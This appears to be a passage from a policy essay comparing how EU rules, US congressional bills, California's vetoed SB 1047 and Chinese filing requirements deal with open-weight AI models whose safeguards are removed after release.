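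For now, the EU relies mainly on the original provider. Companies that follow the voluntary code of practice for systemic-risk models must test them with elicitation as good as a realistic attacker's and leave a safety margin for improvements after the test. This is close to worst-case fine-tuning with a safety buffer, so European rules already address elicitation techniques indirectly, by making the developer plan for them.

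### Banning a purpose

*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026) announced the EU's newest prohibition, a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It applies based on what an AI system is for, regardless of compute, so an image model fine-tuned for only a few euros can still be covered.

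Regulation by purpose suits nudification apps because they have practically no legitimate use and their sellers have to advertise what the apps do to attract customers. Neither is true of elicitation techniques. The same fine-tuning method may help both a cancer researcher and a poisoner, and somebody distributing a stripped model could get around a purpose-based ban by relabelling it, which is also the weakness of Hugging Face's policy. Such a ban could still work against services that openly sell help with cyberattacks or weapons, but it would not restrict the general methods those services use.

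### Bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

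In Transformer's account, all three address developers and their models, and none has a separate rule for people who modify a model after its release. Approval before release would at least improve on the current voluntary review, which leaves out open weights. Its value for open models would depend on whether the regulator tested a version without safeguards and left a safety margin for later techniques. The liability provision's phrase "unintended actions" fits an AI agent that goes wrong by itself better than a model that does what a criminal asks after the criminal has removed its safeguards. In the second case, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was still responsible.

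An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care against critical harms from modified copies as well as from the model itself. Responsibility would have passed to the modifier only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Critics objected that the rule would discourage developers from publishing weights, and it probably would have. But it put the duty on the developer, who could still prevent harm through a single decision before release, rather than on someone who removes a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars and is hard to find.

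### What China requires

China matters more than any other country here, because its companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Companies had completed this filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The provider is responsible for the model's outputs and training data, and the regulator can fine or suspend it.

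These duties apply to public services. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for people in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. An open-weight developer that also runs a chatbot in China, as most of the big ones do, has to file the model behind it. The rules don't cover someone in another country who downloads the weights, removes their safeguards and runs them privately. The assessment has also focused heavily on political and other prohibited content, so a model could pass it and still help a hacker considerably.

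Officials have begun to recognise the problem. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, warns that criminals could misuse open-source models and that flaws in a base model can spread to everything people build on it. But the framework is advisory, and although Chinese developers face binding review of what their chatbots tell users in China, apparently no binding rule requires them to test what others could make their published weights do.
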